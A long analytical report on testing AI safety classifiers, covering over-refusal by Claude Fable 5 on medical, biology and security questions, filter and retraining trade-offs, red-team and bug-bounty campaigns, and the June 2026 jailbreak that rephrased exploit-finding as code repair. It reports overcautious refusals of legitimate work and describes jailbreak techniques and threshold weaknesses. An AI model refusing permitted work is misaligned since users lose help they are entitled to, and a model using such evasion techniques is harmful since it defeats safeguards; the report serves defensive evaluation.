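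*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found even higher refusal rates on medical questions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions in eight sets, depending on the set. On the four text-only sets, two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4%. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Preclinical basic science made up 92% of those refusals but only 45% of the questions it answered. The 99.4% rate was on a test that asked the model to suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. Rewording the request made little difference, and the model still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

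The refusals also distorted the measurement of the model's ability. When refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on the licensing questions, below all three other models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, and the others scored between 94.3% and 96%. A developer whose test suite records only right and wrong answers could mistake a classifier problem for a decline in the model.

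Other benchmarks pair requests that a model should refuse with similar ones that it should answer. *BioTIER* (2026) does this for biology, following FORTRESS, which covers several kinds of weapons and crime. The biosecurity organization SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous questions and the most cautious refused almost all of them. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones, so that score is meaningful only alongside the score on the harmless ones. Earlier work on OR-Bench found a strong correlation across 32 models between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, the same pattern that Wintermute and colleagues found.

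BioTIER and *BioSecBench-Refusal* cover only biology. Security researchers probably have similar trouble, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. Google DeepMind found this overlap when it built its probes to detect hacking.

A refused user may also switch to another model. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes asking for help with the genetic diversity of the Lassa virus in Nigeria as part of vaccine research. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, and the Chinese model DeepSeek helped. This is one person's account, but it shows a harm that a developer's refusal rate doesn't measure. If the work moves to a model with weaker safeguards, the refusal has protected nobody and the developer has lost a legitimate user.

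### Reducing refusals by rewriting the constitution

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains the high rates that Okonkwo and colleagues found. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Starting with a broad classifier let the company release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. A software maker does something similar when it switches off a vulnerable feature until a fix is ready.

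Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use content (research that could serve good or bad purposes). In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, with the largest improvements for questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Fable 5 still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company is developing vetted access to these areas for professionals.

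The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the rates before and after the update. If the update had the same effect on the licensing questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' test, refusals there would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6%, which is still several times the older models' rate. Anthropic also published no numbers on whether the new classifier still blocked known jailbreaks.

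When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 is supposed to hand it to a less capable Claude model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their July tests, where all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, most with no text. Perhaps the handover worked only in some of Anthropic's products at that time. A refusal is much worse for the user without the handover, so a test of over-refusal should record what the user receives through each way of accessing the model.

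### A new filter for each jailbreak, or one retrained classifier

A developer can respond to each new jailbreak by adding another filter or by retraining the existing classifier. Added filters accumulate false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, and the filters make their mistakes independently, the share blocked by at least one of n filters is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each of 20 filters wrongly flags 0.01% of exchanges, the combined rate is about 0.2%, or 20,000 exchanges a day on a service that handles 10 million. Each filter's false positives look negligible when it is tested alone, so the developer has no reason to reject any one filter.

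This risk is extreme for the regular expressions that Peng and colleagues tested, because the method tries to write one for each of about 5,000 attacks and variants. Even if each pattern matched only one harmless request in 10 million, and no two matched the same one, 5,000 patterns would block 0.05% of harmless traffic, the same share as Anthropic's entire 2026 system.

Combining filters adds fewer false refusals when they make the same mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses on 100 harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. The model refused eight with no defense, 26 with a guard model, and 26 with a probe on its activations. Both totals of 26 include the original eight, so using the two defenses together would refuse between 26 and 44 prompts, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

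A retrained classifier doesn't have this problem if the developer resets its threshold to the same flag rate each time. On the hypothetical service, it would block 5,000 exchanges a day before and after every update, but the people affected would change. Suppose that a new jailbreak hides requests in computer code. Retraining raises the scores of code in general, and the developer raises the threshold slightly to keep the total at 5,000. Some biology students can now get answers, while some programmers get refusals for the first time. The flag rate doesn't show this regression for the programmers.

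A developer can measure this shift by running both versions on the same traffic. If each flags 5,000 exchanges, with 3,000 in common, the update has stopped blocking 2,000 exchanges and started blocking 2,000 others. Reading a sample of the newly blocked exchanges would quickly show whether they are mostly code.

### Old jailbreaks that work again

Accumulated filters do have the advantage that the old ones keep working, whereas retraining a classifier can undo an earlier fix in two ways. The training adjusts weights that the classifier also uses to recognize older attacks, so their scores may fall. An older attack can also get through because the threshold has moved. Suppose an old jailbreak scored 0.62 when the threshold was 0.60. After the update it scores 0.66, but the developer has had to raise the threshold to 0.70 to keep the same flag rate, so the jailbreak gets through again despite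 its higher score.

Sharma and colleagues advise developers to build regression evaluations because a new classifier can look better overall while becoming particularly vulnerable to one type of jailbreak. They don't report how often this happens. Peng and colleagues' benchmark can't show this either, because the classifier learns all six types of attack in one update. Measuring forgetting would require adding the attacks one at a time and retesting all the earlier ones after each update.

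As a precaution, the developer can keep every old jailbreak and its variants in the training data. With 20 new jailbreaks a year and 1,000 variants of each, this would add only 20,000 examples a year, which is small for this kind of training. Keeping them does not fully solve the problem of the moving threshold, so the developer still has to test old attacks separately.

### Changes in traffic, language and format

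A classifier's flag rate can also change when the classifier doesn't. If a disease outbreak doubles the share of biology questions on the invented service from 1% to 2%, the classifier will refuse about 8,000 of them a day instead of 4,000, and the overall flag rate will rise from 0.05% to about 0.09%. If software automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the rate at 0.05%, it would raise the threshold in response to the outbreak, and attacks that the classifier used to stop would get through. A fixed flag rate is useful for comparing two versions of the classifier on the same traffic, but it would be a poor automatic control.

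An overall rate also hides problems in small groups. If 1% of users write in a particular language and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of their requests, this adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues translated training examples into other languages, which should help, but only a test in each language would show whether it was enough.

Unusual formats can cause false alarms too. The 2025 input classifier's instructions treat any attempt to set up a cipher or a new language as harmful, whatever the content, so the classifier could block a student with a cryptography exercise or a novelist inventing a language. A developer checking for over-refusal would not think to test either person's field.

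Prompt length can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Llama Guard 2, which Peng and colleagues used, can process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so their software cut text out of longer prompts. Google DeepMind's tests of probes on very long prompts, described earlier, found both missed attacks and false alarms that didn't appear on short ones.

### A test suite to run before release

A suite that covers these failures needs at least six kinds of test. Sharma and colleagues recommend including real traffic and combinations of jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues add tests of the complete service, because bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks.

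| Test | What the developer runs | Reason to hold the release |
|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak | Fresh variants that the training data did not include | Attack success has not fallen far enough |
| Earlier jailbreaks | All the jailbreaks fixed so far, each with its own score | Any one of them works clearly more often than before |
| Ordinary traffic | Old and new versions side by side on live traffic | The flag rate exceeds the limit, or the newly blocked exchanges have something harmless in common |
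| Sensitive fields | Harmless questions in chemistry, biology, medicine and security, from school level to research level | Refusals rise in any field |
| Languages and formats | Harmful and harmless requests in many languages, as code, and at great length | One language or format does much worse than the rest |
| Whole service | Complete requests through each product | Text reaches the user after a flag, or a blocked request gets no usable reply |

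The test on ordinary traffic can be quick for a large service. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system for a month without letting it block anyone, but an urgent fix can't wait that long. On the invented service, a classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 200 exchanges in an hour, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 14% and so detect a doubling. An hour's test would reveal little about a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic, where the classifier would flag about five exchanges a day. The developer could release the update after the short test and keep watching the small groups afterwards.

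The tests by field and language need many prepared questions. In one *BioFirewall* check, none of five legitimate requests was refused, which is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 45%. *BioFirewall* usefully distinguishes flagging from refusing, with one control set of genes that the system should flag for review but not refuse. A developer with a two-stage classifier could similarly collect harmless requests that the small classifier may pass to the stronger one, but that the stronger one should clear.

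If a developer checks 100 old jailbreaks and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will falsely appear to work again after each update. Rerunning every apparent regression with new variants would separate the real ones from the false alarms. The automated grader can fail too. In the public demo of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid harmful material.

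Developers also have to keep updating the suite. Cunningham and colleagues warn that classifiers can overfit to synthetic tests if developers rely only on those. Each jailbreak added to the training data also becomes less useful as a test, so developers should permanently keep some variants out of training. Even then, the suite checks only for failures that somebody has already seen or imagined, so Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular attacks by human testers.

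## Testing whether the defense holds against people trying to break it

Tests before release show whether an updated classifier blocks the reported jailbreak and its known variants. But when a prompt stops working, attackers reword it or switch to another technique, so the developer also needs to know how well the classifier blocks these new attempts.

Evidence that a classifier works has to come from attempts to get past it, because nobody can check one by reading its weights. A careful reader of the Linux patch, by contrast, could have spotted its mistake about device names.

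Developers can test a defense with replays or red teaming. In a replay test, they run stored attacks against the classifier and count how many get through. In red teaming, people attack the working system, see what it blocks and change their approach. Most of the evidence for rapid response, including the RapidResponseBench results, comes from replays.

### Replaying 10,000 synthetic attacks

The best-known figure for constitutional classifiers also comes from a replay. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The model gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them.

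Sharma and colleagues built their attacks from published jailbreak techniques, internal testers' ideas, and changes to the text such as translation and ciphers. All of the attacks sought answers to questions from a set of ten about chemical weapons. The researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. To include unfamiliar attacks, they also assembled 5,681 from techniques kept out of the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

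The 4.4% success rate is probably a slight underestimate, because the researchers picked the thresholds that did best on their jailbreak data. More importantly, each stored prompt was replayed only once. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would get at least one harmful answer 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single harmful answer is far from a universal jailbreak, but people who keep trying will do better than the average stored prompt.

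### Two months of paid attacks on the prototype

Anthropic paid people to attack an early prototype through the bug bounty company HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten.

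Software graded each answer against a list of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model usually did. For most of the program, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then submit once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, none contained answers to all ten questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required about the same detail as the unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five. The most successful participant got answers to six by that standard across all their reports.

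The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic quotes for this program is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' self-reported hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may push the estimate up.

A bigger reservation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Resisting attack is much easier for a system that refuses so many requests. The result showed that classifiers could hold out against skilled and motivated people for two months, but it did not show that a usable version could.

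The grading also affected the results. Many of the best reports succeeded by rewording a question until it sounded harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. But participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it passed the halfway mark, so the program may have missed some stronger attacks.

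The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the bounty program's queries against several systems. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the queries, the ordinary model to 14%, the model with an input classifier to 2%, and the model with both classifiers to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate is surprisingly low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what the original questions asked for.

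The gap between this 14% and the 86% in the synthetic test shows how much a replay's result depends on who wrote the attacks and which defense they were trying to beat. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers did better than the prototype on the same queries and refused far fewer harmless requests. But no participant had attacked the improved version, and the researchers caution that the comparison may not be fully representative.

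### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public demo from February 3 to 10, 2025, in which visitors could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo had eight levels, each with one chemical-weapons question. Almost 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who passed at least one level spent an estimated combined 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which needed parts of the answer typed in for the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods were too specific to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

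The demo differed from the bounty program in its questions, grading and participants, so the two results can't be used to measure how much weaker one system was. But roughly similar amounts of effort produced no universal jailbreak in the bounty program and one in the demo, where four people got every answer they were asked to get. The successful attacks used familiar methods, including ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of sensitive ones, and prompt injection. Although the classifiers' training data already included examples rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, a determined person could still find a version that got through.

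Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have a harder time. The demo graded every answer immediately, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following its instructions. In normal operation, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and update the classifiers after a breach, if it noticed the attacker in time.

### Four red-team campaigns compared

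In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems that Anthropic had put through similar red teaming. Participants tried to get answers to eight weapons questions, for rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the campaign. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack drew out answers to at least six of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Because some campaigns were much larger than others, the researchers compared the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

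These vulnerabilities are so rare that luck matters a great deal. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare events varies by chance, and it gives a range of true rates that are compatible with each result. For an observed count k, the ends of the 95% interval are the expected counts L and U for which

P(k or more events | L) = 0.025 and P(k or fewer events | U) = 0.025

For the one vulnerability found in the newest system, L is about 0.025 and U is about 5.57. Dividing both by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives a rate between 0.00013 and 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table shows the same calculation for all four systems.

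| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe with Haiku classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 to 0.0281 |

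All four intervals contain every rate from 0.010 to 0.0205, including the four campaigns' combined rate of about 0.0124. If all four systems had that true rate, the expected counts would have been 8.6, 2.8, 7.1 and 2.5, compared with the observed 13, 2, 5 and 1. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ in strength, so a direct comparison is useful. If the newest system and the one with separate input and output classifiers were equally vulnerable, the newest would still look at least this much better about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each received. The evidence is stronger if the three systems that score the answer together with the prompt are grouped. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design, and a difference this large in their favor would occur by chance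 about 4.5% of the time. That supports the change of architecture, although a grouping chosen after seeing the results deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

The data aren't enough to rank the three later systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe the newest as the most robust they evaluated, and it has the lowest measured rate, but one more discovery would have doubled that rate. The testers would have had to send about 560,000 queries and still find only one vulnerability for its interval to fall entirely below the oldest system's. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats each discovery as independent, while a person who finds one jailbreak can often turn it into another.

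The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and shifted money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. Practice material would help people find vulnerabilities, but lower pay for partial success might lead them to abandon an attack that answered six questions, so the changes could have raised or lowered the number of vulnerabilities found. The same rules applied to the probe system, so the last two rows can be compared more directly than the others.

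The four systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters for the exchange classifier and its predecessor, because the classifiers determine most of the system's resistance to jailbreaks.

The time it took to find an attack is even harder to interpret. In the oldest system, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. They found one in the system with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none in the newest system, where the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery in every other system took less time. But a system with 13 discoveries has more chances of a quick one than a system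 with only one, so the newest system's longer time may be due to the small number of discoveries. The researchers prefer the rate per query, because the other measures depend more on how much testing a system received.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and made one discovery. By the same Poisson calculation, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as one discovery every 310 hours or so, about two months of full-time work for one person.

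A footnote on the two-stage cascade is perhaps more informative than the rates. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore reflected who took part more than whether such a jailbreak existed. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result from outside experts for the probe system.

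### What a successful evasion costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still produce poor answers. The two evasions described earlier cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The model's advantage over guessing therefore fell from 49 points to 7 with one evasion and to 24 with the other.

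Errors add up over a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which making a weapon takes N steps and the attacker needs help with each. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at every step and only partial information otherwise. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

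By the same multiplication, if each step were one GPQA question, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be about 5% for the undisguised model, 0.08% with the milder evasion and 0.001% with the stronger one.

Both calculations overstate the protection. They assume the steps are independent and equally hard, and they don't account for an attacker who asks again, combines jailbreaks, or finds a missing step in a textbook or another company's model. Sharma and colleagues call theirs an illustration, not a precise estimate.

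Not every jailbreak makes the model much less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks that extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that getting past a classifier will degrade the model's answers, and has to measure the loss separately for each jailbreak. The losses from the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested differed widely.

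### How long government experts need

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It now reports how much expert time each one took, which is a better measure of a defense than whether a jailbreak exists. It compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got answers about biological weapons. Getting such answers from the later model took over seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI credits such gains to better safety training, live monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for discovered jailbreaks.

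The figures are for experts, and the institute expects novices to need far longer. The testers also had better access than attackers have.

The 2026 figures don't show a further rise. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The seven hours, though, were for biology. AISI often finds other subjects much easier to break than biology, where companies have concentrated their defenses and fewer harmless requests look like harmful ones. Six hours for hacking could be much longer than the same test would have taken a year earlier, but AISI has published no comparable figure from then.

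Resistance to attack varies as much between companies as between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, estimates that jailbreaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. AISI also found almost no relation between models' general ability and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). More capable models can even be easier to attack if they can process a language or code that their classifier can't. A developer who upgrades the main model but keeps the old classifier could therefore weaken a defense that had passed its tests.

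In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A model can perform very differently against replayed attacks and fresh ones, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested it and three other models in July 2026 and reported the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200.

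AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarized OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and apparently didn't reduce the model's scores on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

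Those fixes may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI tested the model after launch. But FAR.AI used only known techniques, which developers can prepare for, and it describes its standard as "a floor, not a ceiling". Even for these attacks, no successes in 1,500 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about one in 500. The test is most useful for finding models that are still vulnerable to published attacks, as two of the four were.

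Testing with new attacks is also slow compared with the updates it is supposed to check. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak within 10 days, but repeating its latest red-teaming campaign of 1,736 hours would take 20 people working full time a little over two weeks. Even then, the campaign would be too small to show whether an update had halved the number of vulnerabilities. So a developer has to ship an urgent fix after replay tests and continue red teaming afterwards. OpenAI does roughly this with GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, plans to keep automated red teaming running while the model is in use, and retests each reported jailbreak after blocking it. The retest confirms only that the reported attack no longer works. Developers can learn whether the update also made new jailbreaks harder to find only later, from how long the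 next tester takes to find one.

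## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and the classifier that answered it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers that block help with hacking, and the US government had intervened. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic publicly explained the flaw, the fix and the side effects, but left out several numbers that outsiders would need to check its account.

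### The launch and Amazon's finding

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anyone who got past the hacking classifiers completely would therefore have had Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

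In its launch post, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. An outside partner sent openly harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

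Amazon's researchers used a simpler method. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has read their paper, describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 also wrote code in one case that showed how to exploit the flaw.

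Repairing a flaw requires finding it, so the answer to a permitted request to fix code contained much of what the classifier had just blocked. This type of jailbreak is also harder to patch than one that uses a cipher. Few people use ciphers in ordinary conversations, so a classifier can learn to treat them as suspicious, but programmers routinely ask for code to be fixed.

Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury secretary to the finding. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order under export control law to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

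### Four categories of request

Whether Fable 5's safeguards failed badly depends on what Anthropic meant them to stop. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its hacking classifiers are designed to distinguish. In the table, "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
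| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, investigating break-ins | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

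Prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk activities are part of a security professional's normal work, and their legitimacy depends on who does them and with whose permission. A classifier can't check either from the text of a request, so Anthropic blocked high-risk activities for all Fable 5 users.

The safety margin, the zone of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, overlaps considerably with the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request had to look clearly safe to get through, so attackers had to disguise harmful requests much more thoroughly.

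The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Security professionals triggered them much more often. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO in June that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to another model. Anthropic itself lists incident response as benign.

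### The dispute over severity

On the day of the order, Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone. That follows if no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic suspected that none currently can.

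Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could still use the other models.

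Moussouris goes further and denies that the technique was a bypass. In her view, the model found a flaw, fixed it and tested the fix, as defenders do every day. She created Microsoft's first bug bounty and served on the US expert group that renegotiated export controls on hacking software, so her opinion carries weight. But Anthropic chose to show her the paper, and by her own account she appears to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security specialists asked the government to lift the controls, so most of them must have relied on descriptions of the paper.

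The government published much less of its reasoning, and the order contained no technical details. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's claim that the technique gave Fable 5 users the capabilities of Mythos. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official gave another reason, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The order may have been a response to Anthropic's conduct as much as to the jailbreak.

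People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a narrower account in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said the concerns centered on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which are programs that show an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams use these programs to understand what they have to repair. But Anthropic's high-risk category includes exploit development, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By Anthropic's own categories, Fable 5 should therefore have blocked at least one answer in Amazon's report, even though an attacker could have gotten the same help elsewhere.

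The two sides also seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic's comparison covers the answers that Amazon's researchers obtained. A government worried about Mythos-level hacking would want to know whether the same rewording also works on harder code, with flaws that only this model can find. If it does, the technique is much more serious than the examples suggest. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no test on harder code. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic on what Amazon demonstrated but doesn't settle whether the technique would have worked on harder code.

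Anthropic's severity scale, drafted afterwards, gives its lowest grade to jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's existing tools. The government had no such scale in June and might not have accepted one written by the company under suspicion.

### The new classifier and the 99% claim

Anthropic worked with the government to patch the jailbreak, training a classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

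The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company doesn't say how many attempts it made, whether it varied the wording or the code, or who judged the answers. Even with no failures, a test would need about 300 independent attempts to support a claim of 99%. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing center, also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and new ones were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures from CAISI's tests. Because CAISI's judgment was the same for both, it is reassuring about the system as a whole but can't show that the new classifier improved it.

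The 99% block rate also applies to only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. As with the replay tests in earlier sections, a high block rate on a reported attack is weak evidence that the classifier would stop an attacker who rewords it further or tries something unrelated. Anthropic published no block rate for new variants of Amazon's technique, which would have been the most useful number for judging whether the patch would last.

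The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this when it announced the fix but gave no figure. Debugging and repairing known flaws are on its list of benign uses, so the patch that stopped the jailbreak also interfered with work that Anthropic wanted to allow. Moussouris had predicted something like this two weeks earlier. She argued that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that blocking them would make the model worse at defense.

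The new classifier made an already strict model stricter for users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that people had complained about the restrictions during the first release, before the classifier was added. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions also dates from that period. Without a second figure from July, nobody outside the company can say how much worse the refusals became.

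### Building the fix and satisfying the government

The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic doesn't say when it finished the classifier. It can often fix a jailbreak of its weapons classifiers within 10 days, so this one may have been ready well before June 30, though a classifier that has to separate hacking from ordinary programming may well take longer to get right.

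Government approval seems to have accounted for much of the delay. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards, so its users' two-week wait didn't depend on a better classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

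Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists conditions that no classifier could meet by itself. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The New York Times report in Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, adds that the department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

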